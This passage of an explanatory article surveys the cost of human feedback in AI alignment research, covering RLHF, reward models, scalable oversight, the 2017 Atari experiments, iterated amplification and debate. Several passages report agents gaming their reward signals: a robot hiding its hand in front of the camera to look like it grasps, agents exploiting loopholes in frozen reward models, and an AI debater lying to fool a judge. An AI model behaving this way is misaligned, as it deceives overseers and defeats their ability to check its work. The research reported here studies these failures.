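# The cost of human feedback in AI alignment experiments

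## Why alignment experiments need human judgement and how its cost adds up

In artificial intelligence (AI), human feedback is any judgement, rating, comparison or demonstration that a person supplies to train or test a system. Researchers rely on it most heavily in AI alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the field's problem as how to create agents that act in line with their user's intentions. A program can tell who won a game of chess, so a chess system can train without human judgement. No such program exists for most of what people want from an assistant, so a researcher who needs to know whether a summary is faithful or a refusal is reasonable has to ask a person.

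Asking people for their judgement takes money and time, often each time an experiment runs. This expense has influenced which alignment ideas researchers could test and has led many of them to replace people with something cheaper.

### Forms of feedback and how training uses them

Raters, the people paid to give feedback, may be crowdworkers who take small jobs online or experts in some field. A rater can give an output a rating, such as a score from 1 to 7. Ratings carry a lot of information, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that people calibrate such scores poorly and find scoring harder than comparing outputs.

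Most projects therefore ask for preference comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two outputs. A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is, which can make the results misleading. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a rater always values actions of type A at 1. The rater values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and, because of an oversight, at 0 in the rest. B is worth more on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

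In a demonstration, a person produces an example of the wanted behaviour, such as an answer for the system to imitate. In interactive judging, a person takes part in an exchange, for example by questioning a model or following a debate between two models, then gives a verdict. Demonstrations and interactive judging usually take longer than comparisons.

Training a modern system on human judgements alone would require people to read far more outputs than they could. So researchers collect a limited number of judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an output. When the judgements are comparisons, researchers adjust the reward model until it tends to score the output that raters preferred higher than the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy, which is the system itself viewed as a rule for choosing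 actions or outputs, to score well on the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. The method spread after Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and it became the main way of adapting large language models before release.

This procedure has a mismatch that affects the cost. The raters judged outputs from the policy before training, but training optimizes for high predicted scores on the policy's outputs as it changes. The further the policy moves from its starting point, the less the original judgements cover its current outputs.

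### Labels that keep and feedback that goes stale

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described the economic side of this mismatch in *Efficient feedback*, a short essay on AI control, his term for roughly what researchers now call alignment. The surviving copy is undated, but the essay probably dates from 2015 or the first weeks of 2016, because it appears in the contents list of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and Christiano last edited the blog's main page on the AI Alignment Forum on 2 February 2016.

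Christiano begins with image classification, where the correct label for a photograph, such as "dog", is the same for every model. Once people have labelled a large collection, every later model can train on it, so the labelling cost per model falls with each reuse.

Christiano's main example is a system that answers questions. Researchers could build a reusable collection for this too, by paying people to write good answers, but he thought it would provide a poor training signal. Any answer unlike the human one would count as worthless, however good. The system would also be pushed to answer as a human would, when it might do better to use mechanical but clear phrasing or admit that it does not know some common-sense fact. The collection also would not cover real conversations well, because users respond to a system's errors with corrections and clarifying questions that rarely come up between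 people.

The alternative is to let the system answer and have a person score the result. This rewards any answer that works, including ones no human would have written. But each score applies to one answer from one system. A system with a different training algorithm will give different answers, and so will the original system after more training, so the old scores become a weak guide. Feedback on the current policy's own answers is called on-policy feedback, and people must keep providing it as the policy changes.

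Researchers have to judge how often to collect new human feedback. Casper and colleagues describe the usual practice with language models as collecting fresh preference labels after a certain number of training steps. Researchers who do this too often throw away information still left in the old labels. If they wait too long, the policy produces outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, and without new labels they will have trouble noticing.

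Christiano wrote that the expense of human feedback already seemed to be a serious obstacle to concrete research on many aspects of AI control. This was partly because he thought methods with more human involvement tended to be safer, so the methods he most wanted to study were also the most expensive to try. He gave the example of training systems to explain their own behaviour. The range of possible explanations is enormous, the right one may depend on the algorithm doing the explaining, and machine explanations may look quite unlike human ones. An archive of human explanations would therefore not be enough, and people would have to judge the explanations each system produced. The essay gives no prices or label counts, so it is evidence of how one researcher in the area saw the problem but does not measure it.

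He proposed three remedies. One, which he called "learning to give feedback", trains an evaluator to predict the human ratings and uses it to train the question-answering system while both continue to learn. The evaluator is essentially a reward model. Christiano was unsure whether it should produce scores or comparisons, but he saw one advantage in comparisons. Standards should rise as the system improves, so a scale of scores would need continual adjustment, while a model of which answer is better could stay the same.

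Active learning means asking people only about the cases where an answer would be most informative. Semi-supervised learning combines the scarce human feedback with other data, labelled and unlabelled. Both were already standard topics in machine learning, but Christiano noted that ordinary work on them assumes labelled data is scarce. In alignment research, traditional labelled data may be plentiful while on-policy feedback is scarce.

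None of these remedies makes on-policy feedback as reusable as a labelled photograph. An evaluator spreads each judgement over many training steps, but it has learned from one system's answers at one stage, and its predictions get worse as that system changes. Active learning needs a good estimate of where the evaluator is uncertain, and Casper and colleagues warn that the usual estimates for deep networks can be unreliable. The remedies are still very useful because they reduce the number of judgements per run. Work on them continues, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, reports a large gain in data efficiency from an algorithm that updates the reward model and the language model step by step as new choices come in.

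### The original meaning of scalable oversight

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read research agenda that Christiano co-authored, named the same difficulty "scalable oversight". The paper listed it among five practical problems that could lead to accidents with machine learning systems. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as consulting a person, but doing so often is too expensive. The danger is that the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets.

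"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer cares about something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No user will do that after every practice session, so training has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can satisfy that signal without cleaning the office, for example by hiding a mess under the rug.

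Amodei and colleagues suggested studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes, or attempts at the task, but researchers measure its performance on all of them. In the active version, the agent can request the reward for the episodes where it would be most useful. A simple baseline learns only from the episodes where the agent sees its reward, so it learns slowly. The aim is for the agent to use the other episodes as well, and learn nearly as fast as if it had seen every reward.

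Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next. In Space Invaders, an agent might work out the scoring by requesting the reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as when enemy ships blow up. None of this would require paying a rater, because the software already computes the reward and the experimenter merely withholds most of it. The researchers left human feedback for later, when learning had become efficient enough to make it practical.

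The 2016 definition assumes that a good evaluation exists but is expensive. Researchers have since used the term more broadly, to include tasks that people cannot judge well however much is spent. Both ideas appear in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that funded his work. Christiano says there that a good evaluation of a decision the machine made in one second might take several hours. An amateur chess player can similarly come to understand a stronger player's move by studying the alternatives for hours. When the machine is better than its evaluators at nearly everything, he expects them to need help from other AI systems. For someone planning an experiment, the line between expensive and impossible is blurry anyway, because most research budgets cannot cover a judgement that takes a specialist a week, even though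 the specialist could make it.

### The bill for one experiment

The direct cost of the labels is a simple product:

**cost = labels per run × time per label × hourly pay × number of runs**

Suppose that one training run needs 5,000 preference comparisons, that each takes 30 seconds, and that raters earn $20 an hour. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The comparisons would take about 42 hours and cost about $833, which seems affordable.

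The last factor, the number of runs, is easy to overlook. An experiment needs comparisons, so suppose it has four conditions: the new method, the old one and two variants. Reinforcement learning with deep networks is also unstable, and Casper and colleagues note that results can depend heavily on how a run is initialised. Researchers therefore repeat each condition with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. With five seeds per condition, there are 20 runs. Experiments rarely work as first designed, and if the team runs the whole set three times while revising the design, the total is 60 runs. The rating then takes 2,500 hours and costs $50,000, the same amount that Kumar lists as the recommended grant for Christiano's entire project on human oversight.

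If the task needs experts who charge $110 an hour and take ten minutes over each comparison, a comparison costs $18.33, up from about 17 cents. The hourly rate accounts for a factor of 5.5 and the extra time for a factor of 20. One run then costs about $92,000, and the same 60-run design costs $5.5 million. In this example, slow judgements raise the cost more than high wages do, which is a reason to look for ways to speed up expert judgements.

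These totals assume that every run needs its own labels. If runs can share them, the total falls steeply:

| Labels shared | Sets of 5,000 labels | Cost with crowdworkers | Cost with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60 | $50,000 | $5.5 million |
| Across seeds | 12 | $10,000 | $1.1 million |
| Across seeds and revisions | 4 | $3,333 | about $367,000 |
| Across all runs | 1 | $833 | about $92,000 |

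Runs can share labels when the labelled outputs do not depend on the run. If the four conditions are four ways of fitting a reward model to the same comparisons, one set of labels is enough for all of them. Researchers can also reuse old labels after fixing a bug in the training code, but probably not after rewriting the raters' instructions. A condition that changes the form of the feedback, such as from comparisons to ratings, needs its own labels.

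With on-policy feedback, runs can share far fewer labels. All runs that begin from the same model produce the same kind of output at the start, so they can share the first batch of labels. If the 5,000 comparisons come in five rounds of 1,000, sharing the first round across all 60 runs cuts the crowdworker bill from $50,000 to about $40,200. By the second round the policies have begun to diverge, and each run needs its own labels.

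Sharing labels also has scientific drawbacks. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on a fixed set of labels is likely to generalise badly to the new policy's outputs. And when all five seeds use the same labels, the spread between their results reflects only the randomness of training, not how much the outcome might have changed with other raters or samples.

Testing also costs money. Even if the runs share all their training labels, each finished policy produces its own outputs, and the researchers have to find out whether people like them. With 200 test comparisons for each of the 60 policies, testing costs $2,000, more than twice the price of the shared training set.

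### Costs that the formula leaves out

Raters disagree, and making the data more reliable by collecting several labels per comparison multiplies the cost. In the three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, while random labels would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and raters err independently, two raters who agree 63% of the time are each right about 76% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 85% of the time, at three times the cost. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because raters share misconceptions and their mistakes are often correlated. When raters disagree because their values differ, there may be no right answer.

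Quality checks also take money and attention. Projects often pay raters by the example, which gives them a reason to hurry, and Casper and colleagues report that some people hired for such work use chatbots to do it. An experiment meant to measure human judgement may then be measuring a chatbot's. Researchers can include questions with known answers or have some items rated twice, but somebody must prepare these checks and read the results.

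Before collecting feedback, the team has to recruit raters, write instructions and train the raters, and these choices affect the findings. OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements, which Casper and colleagues describe as a clear selection effect in the data. They also found no public research, as of 2023, on how the wording of instructions changes the feedback. A pilot with hurried instructions can save money but leave the team unsure whether a poor result came from the method or from raters misunderstanding the task.

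A larger budget can only partly reduce the calendar time an experiment takes. Twenty raters working 25 hours a week could finish the 2,500 hours of the crowdworker design in five weeks, while twenty experts on the same schedule would need 100 weeks for the expert design. Both estimates assume that the raters always have something to judge, but with on-policy feedback they frequently have to wait, because each round of labels must be complete before training can produce new outputs. The three revisions must also happen in sequence, since the team needs the results of one version before it can improve the next. An experiment that runs without people can start again the same evening, and this may matter more than the money to a researcher who is still looking for a design that works.

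Researchers have responded to these costs in four ways. Some try to get more from each human judgement by training reward models, choosing better questions and reusing data. Others replace the human in the experiment with a program or model. Some combine many labels from a model with a few from people, and use the human labels to correct the model's errors. Others have postponed experiments to work on theory first, because they think they should know which method deserves the money before they spend it.

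## Two Atari experiments of 2017, one affordable and one not

In 2017 two teams tested human oversight of agents learning to play Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of the agent's play and trained a reward model on their answers, much as Christiano had proposed in his essay. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch every action and block the disastrous ones. Neither experiment needed more than about five hours of human time per game. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, concluded that learning from human feedback now took little enough human time to be practical, whereas Saunders and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, calculated that their method would take months or years of labour on harder tasks.

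### From comparisons to a reward

Both teams used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In an Atari game the reward is normally the score. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the agent, so that it could learn the goal only from people, and used the score afterwards to measure the result. Three processes ran at the same time:

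1. The policy played the game, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The software kept refitting the reward model to the comparisons that had come in.

The reward model gives each moment of play a number, and adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, R. To connect the totals with people's choices, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

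**P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))**

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the rater picks clip 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks clip 2, it is 1.31, and training raises clip 2's total relative to clip 1's. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the totals to make the predicted probability of people's actual choices as high as possible.

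People sometimes press the wrong key. If two clips have totals of 10 and 0, the plain formula gives a vote for the worse clip a one-in-22,000 chance, so a single slip could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of either choice at 5% or more.

### What the comparisons cost

The team tried eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and seven Atari games. People made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most raters were contractors who got a sentence or two of instructions per task and played each game for five minutes before rating it. An average comparison took three to five seconds, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

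With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder. The agents learned a good deal in most of them, but in Q*bert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at the speed of the clips. The raters saw roughly five hours of it, and the reward model scored the rest. Using short clips instead of single frames also saved labour. Raters need a moment to understand any scene, so comparing two frames takes nearly as long as comparing two short clips, but it gives the reward model much less information.

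Active learning, another of the remedies in Christiano's essay, did less well. The team trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the work in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) and went back to random choice, because selection by disagreement had brought no improvement. They also gave the agent a few expert demonstrations to imitate before the comparisons began, which typically halved the human time needed for the same performance.

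Christiano and colleagues priced a single Atari run in a footnote. A day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. Five hours of labour, enough for about 5,000 comparisons, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that because the two costs were so close, further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the labels would cut the total only from $61 to $43, and even free labels would leave the $25 for training.

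This conclusion depends on each label taking only a few seconds. If each of the 5,000 comparisons took ten minutes, the labour would cost about $6,000 at the same wage, and using fewer labels would again be the obvious way to save money. Researchers faced a version of this problem when they began buying preference labels for language models, because raters have to read the text before they choose. Leike, Martic and Legg, who had worked on the experiment, already wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that a task could require several thousand comparisons and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

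The researchers also tried behaviour that has no ready-made score. They used 900 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports under an hour of human time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip looked less elegant. Comparing clips was quicker than programming in this case, but the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted.

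Raters who judge at a glance can be misled. In another OpenAI example, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

### Human raters against a synthetic oracle

Many of the runs in the 2017 paper used a synthetic oracle instead of people. This program looks up the true reward of both clips and picks the one with more, instantly and without mistakes. It needs a task where the true reward exists, so it can test the method but cannot replace people on the tasks the method is meant for.

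On most of the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's, so a researcher who budgeted from oracle results might need up to twice as many human labels. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better than the oracle. Their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

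In Atari, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was because raters made errors, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with one another, and the uneven pace of work bunched the labels together. But in the driving game Enduro, the agent with human raters outperformed one trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, whereas raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

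These comparisons are rough. For two of the eight robot tasks, an author gave the feedback because time was short. Each result with human raters also comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Chance can matter a great deal in one run. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the work as a side project, reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) that settings that had seemed to work on a very simple task succeeded in only one of three repeats. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, so a project can cost far more than the $25 price of one run.

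The team also used the oracle for its ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component of a method to see what it contributes. Ablations need so many labels that paying people to provide them would have been much less affordable than paying people to show that the method worked. Testing one change in three runs of one Atari game takes 16,500 comparisons. Testing four changes on all seven games would take 462,000, or more than 500 hours of rating at four seconds each.

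Ibarz and colleagues likewise used the oracle for most of their experiments. When they hired people instead, the human labels gave clearly worse results than the oracle's in three of nine games and better results in one. The raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, but these errors alone did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game. Results also suffered because the raters had their own ideas about good play. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

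An oracle cannot expose that kind of mismatch, because its preferences are computed from the score. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues write in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that synthetic feedback can also miss fatigue, distraction, delays and misunderstood tasks. They still recommend it for comparing methods cheaply and fairly, as long as researchers also run studies with people. Researchers have programmed some later simulated raters to make mistakes, so that their feedback would be more like a person's.

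### Why labels from the start of training were not enough

In one ablation, the team tested how feedback becomes outdated by collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys.

The policy had moved beyond the clumsy early play that the labels covered. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model then predicts too much reward for some unfamiliar situations, and the policy learns to reach them. The labels came from the oracle, so rater error cannot be the explanation.

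In the normal Atari runs, the team therefore collected 500 comparisons before training and spread the rest over the run at a falling rate. It also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, 2,500 were no longer being used.

To test whether a reward model could be reused, Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with fresh labels in any game. They did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual score collapsed. When people keep labelling, they can mark such behaviour down soon after it appears. Researchers therefore cannot count on one run's labels being enough to train another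 agent, even when the game and the goal stay the same.

### A person who watches every action

Saunders and colleagues had the stricter aim of getting an agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that a human overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot do this, because it has to cause a catastrophe, or something close to one, before it can learn to avoid it.

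For about 4.5 hours, a human overseer, one of two authors, watched a slowed-down game and checked each of the agent's actions before it took effect. The overseer blocked any catastrophic action, a safe one took its place, and the agent received a penalty. All the overseer's decisions, including those to let an action through, were used to train a classifier to imitate them. The classifier then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

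Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or die on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised first by the overseer and then by the classifier learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. Road Runner was the hardest game because its catastrophes were more varied, and the classifier prevented most deaths there but not all.

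The researchers also tried penalties without blocking, and those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and relearned it only by entering again. The classifier therefore had to stay in place permanently.

These labels were easier to reuse with new agents than preference comparisons. The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe for agents with other designs and learning algorithms, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Whether an action is catastrophic does not depend on which agent takes it, so a team can try several algorithms after a single oversight phase. The classifier can still fail if a new agent reaches situations unlike those in its training data.

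### Why rare events make labels expensive

Saunders and colleagues wrote down a formula for the human time, C. The overseer spends an average time t on each observation, so C is t multiplied by the number of observations. The classifier needs some number N of catastrophic examples to learn from. If the agent attempts one catastrophe in every ρ observations, the overseer must sit through ρ × N observations to collect them. This gives:

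**C = t × ρ × N**

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The value of ρ was low only because a new agent plays badly and often heads for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the agent had already learned this skill in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used, the cost would have risen from $32 to more than $19,000.

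Nearly all of that money would pay for "safe" labels, which the classifier would already have plenty of. The overseer has to watch the whole time because a catastrophe could happen at any moment. The better the agent behaves, the longer the overseer waits for each useful example.

Catastrophes can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

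The researchers had a milder form of this problem in Space Invaders. Once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the left edge of the screen and never went under the other two. Waiting for examples with those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, which lowered ρ with almost no extra effort.

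They suggested six ways to reduce the human time. They tied only some of these to a factor in the formula, but the others can be matched to one as well:

| Remedy | Factor it lowers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that learns from fewer examples | N | It must still miss almost nothing |
| An agent that learns from fewer observations | ρ, when catastrophes are hard to reach | It may also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, which raises ρ |
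| An agent that seeks out catastrophes early | ρ | The overseer must block many more attempts |
| Calling the overseer only near danger or in new situations | ρ, counting only what the person watches | The system must recognise every new danger |
| Explanations of why an action is catastrophic | N | Each label takes longer, which raises t |
| An agent that predicts consequences with a model of its world | N, because it may foresee a catastrophe without trying it | The model must be right about places the agent has never visited |

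Later researchers have tried several of these. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the same formula to plan oversight of simulated robots. The catastrophes were collisions and boundary crossings that a person could spot in about 0.1 seconds. To lower ρ, they sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid it. Oversight then took three to five hours per task. This method works well in a simulator but could not be used on a real road, where it would mean starting a car just short of a pedestrian.

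*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies mathematically how an agent can call on a person only when needed. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. The aim is for it to become nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

Learning a model of the world has also had some success. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, built a simulator from recordings of people acting safely, then trained a reward model on human feedback about events inside it. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a user drive and crash a car inside such a learned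 simulator for a few minutes. The user then compares clips from the drive and gives reasons for each choice. This replaces constant watching with the kind of comparison that Christiano and colleagues had found needed little human time, and it provides examples of dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The learned simulator is imperfect, however, and the agent may still act unsafely in the real world.

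Human supervision is still expensive when robots train on real hardware. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) calls the need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck" that limits how long and how widely robots can train. *UniIntervene* (2026), a model that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it back, reduced the number of human interventions by 57%.

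### Why the two teams disagreed about cost

The labour in the two experiments cost almost the same. An Atari game took people up to five hours of comparisons in one and 4.5 hours of watching in the other. At the minimum wage, either costs less than $40. The teams disagreed about what would happen next, mainly because they asked people to do different tasks.

Christiano and colleagues needed a reward model that was good enough on the whole. A missed clip did little harm, since the agent was in a simulator and later comparisons could correct the error. They could therefore show people less than 1% of the play, decide in advance how many labels to collect, and ask for fewer as training went on. Saunders and colleagues could not sample this way, because a single unseen action might be catastrophic. The number of labels they needed depended on how often the agent got into trouble and grew as the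 agent improved.

The two papers also made different kinds of cost estimate. Christiano and colleagues compared the costs of labour and computing for runs they had already done, on tasks that a contractor could judge in seconds, while Saunders and colleagues projected their costs onto harder environments. The 2018 version of their paper described keeping a person ready to intervene at all times as "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". A similar projection for preference comparisons would have been higher than the $36 in the footnote, because each judgement takes longer on harder tasks.

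## Iterated amplification tested without people and factored cognition tested with them

A contractor can compare two Atari clips in a few seconds, but a quick opinion on two designs for a city's transit system may be badly wrong, and the real results take years to arrive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and proposes iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems on them. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it better at helping with harder questions.

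The method depends on people being able to split hard questions into parts that someone with little time or context can handle. Stuhlmüller, the head of the non-profit research lab Ought, defines factored cognition as the question of whether and how people can do this. Ought tested it with volunteers and paid participants in 2018 and 2019.

Christiano and colleagues simplified the problem by keeping the machine learning but replacing the person with a program, so their training runs needed no human labour. Ought's experiments needed a great deal of it, because Ought simplified the problem by using more people in place of the machines.

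### How the training works

In the transit example, the person might ask how useful each design would be, how much it would cost and what could go wrong. Each question can be split again, for instance by route or group of passengers. With the answers, the person decides how to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one. Nobody has written down how to score a transit system, so the person's values enter the training through these decisions.

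Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the AI system X. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and can answer only the simplest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, X learns those answers, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up giving roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of H would give, though it may find a quicker way to reach them than the team's steps.

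Without some shortcut, H would have to help produce every training example. The researchers therefore trained another model, H′, to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software records every subquestion H asks and every final answer H gives.
2. H′ learns to predict these decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
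4. X trains on the questions and answers from step 3.

Like a reward model, H′ saves labour but can go out of date. H's decisions depend on X's answers, which change as X improves, so the software has to keep collecting new decisions from H.

### Five toy problems with a program as the human

The researchers tried the method on five problems from computer science. In one, X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after the shuffle is repeated many times. To find where item 5 is after 12 shuffles, H only needs to split them into two sets of six, not follow all 12. H first asks X where item 5 is after six shuffles. If X answers 20, H asks where item 20 goes after another six and passes on the answer.

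A hand-coded program played H in all five problems. The number of times the researchers had to call it varied:

| Problem | What X has to find | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | An item's position after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all values whose positions match a pattern | 10,000 |
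| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained systems directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Systems trained by amplification learned all five problems in almost as few training steps. They used about twice as much computing per question but needed roughly a thousandth as many examples from H.

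If a person had done the program's job at $20 an hour, taking a minute per call (both figures are illustrative), the 24,000 calls for the shortest-path problem would have cost $8,000. Providing ten million correct answers at the same rate would have cost $3.3 million. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more human decisions than their toy problems, since imitating H might require a good language model. They still thought a large saving was likely to remain, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without that help.

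The experiment tested whether X's early mistakes would compound, since X learns from answers built partly from its own earlier answers, with no outside score to correct it. In these five problems the mistakes did not compound, and training was stable.

But the program always had a correct way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. The set-up was convenient in other ways too. The program got correct answers whenever it looked up a basic fact, such as where one shuffle sends an item. The training questions already covered the subquestions that would come up, which the designer of a realistic system would have to ensure.

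The paper gives reasons to expect that people could do the program's job. The splitting need not be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself under a person's direction even if they do only 10% better than one copy alone. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries and conflicting interests that companies and other organisations have to manage. Even with those problems, organisations often achieve far more than any one member could. The argument is plausible, but testing it requires people.

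### The case for replacing machines with people

Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, proposed experiments with no machine learning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They worried that alignment methods rely on people to reason well, while researchers were testing these methods on video games and toy tasks, where weaknesses in human reasoning may never show up. They expected the problems to appear in discussions of difficult, value-laden questions, but the AI systems of the time could not hold such discussions.

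Irving and Askell's solution was to have people play the AI systems' parts. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in interface design, in which a person plays the machine, except that here the person would not be hidden. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. With human debaters, researchers could start to learn whether people are good enough judges before better AI was available. Irving and Askell thought a negative result would be especially informative, because they expected alignment to get harder as systems became more capable.

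Every participant in this kind of experiment costs money. The researchers need a question with a known answer, a judge who does not know it, and debaters who do. The debaters must also be skilled, because an honest debater may beat a clumsy liar even when a better liar would have fooled the judge. Irving and Askell pointed out that training debaters adds time and cost, and that changing the task may mean retraining them or finding new ones.

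People can also be poor substitutes for machines. In a prototype, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could ruin the game by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to lie fluently at that speed, but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which an experiment makes a method look safe when it is not.

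They also could not rule out that an advanced AI system might eventually need input from thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. At $20 an hour, ten million interactions would cost about $1.7 million if each took 30 seconds, and $50 million if each were a debate that took 15 minutes to judge.

### Splitting questions among volunteers

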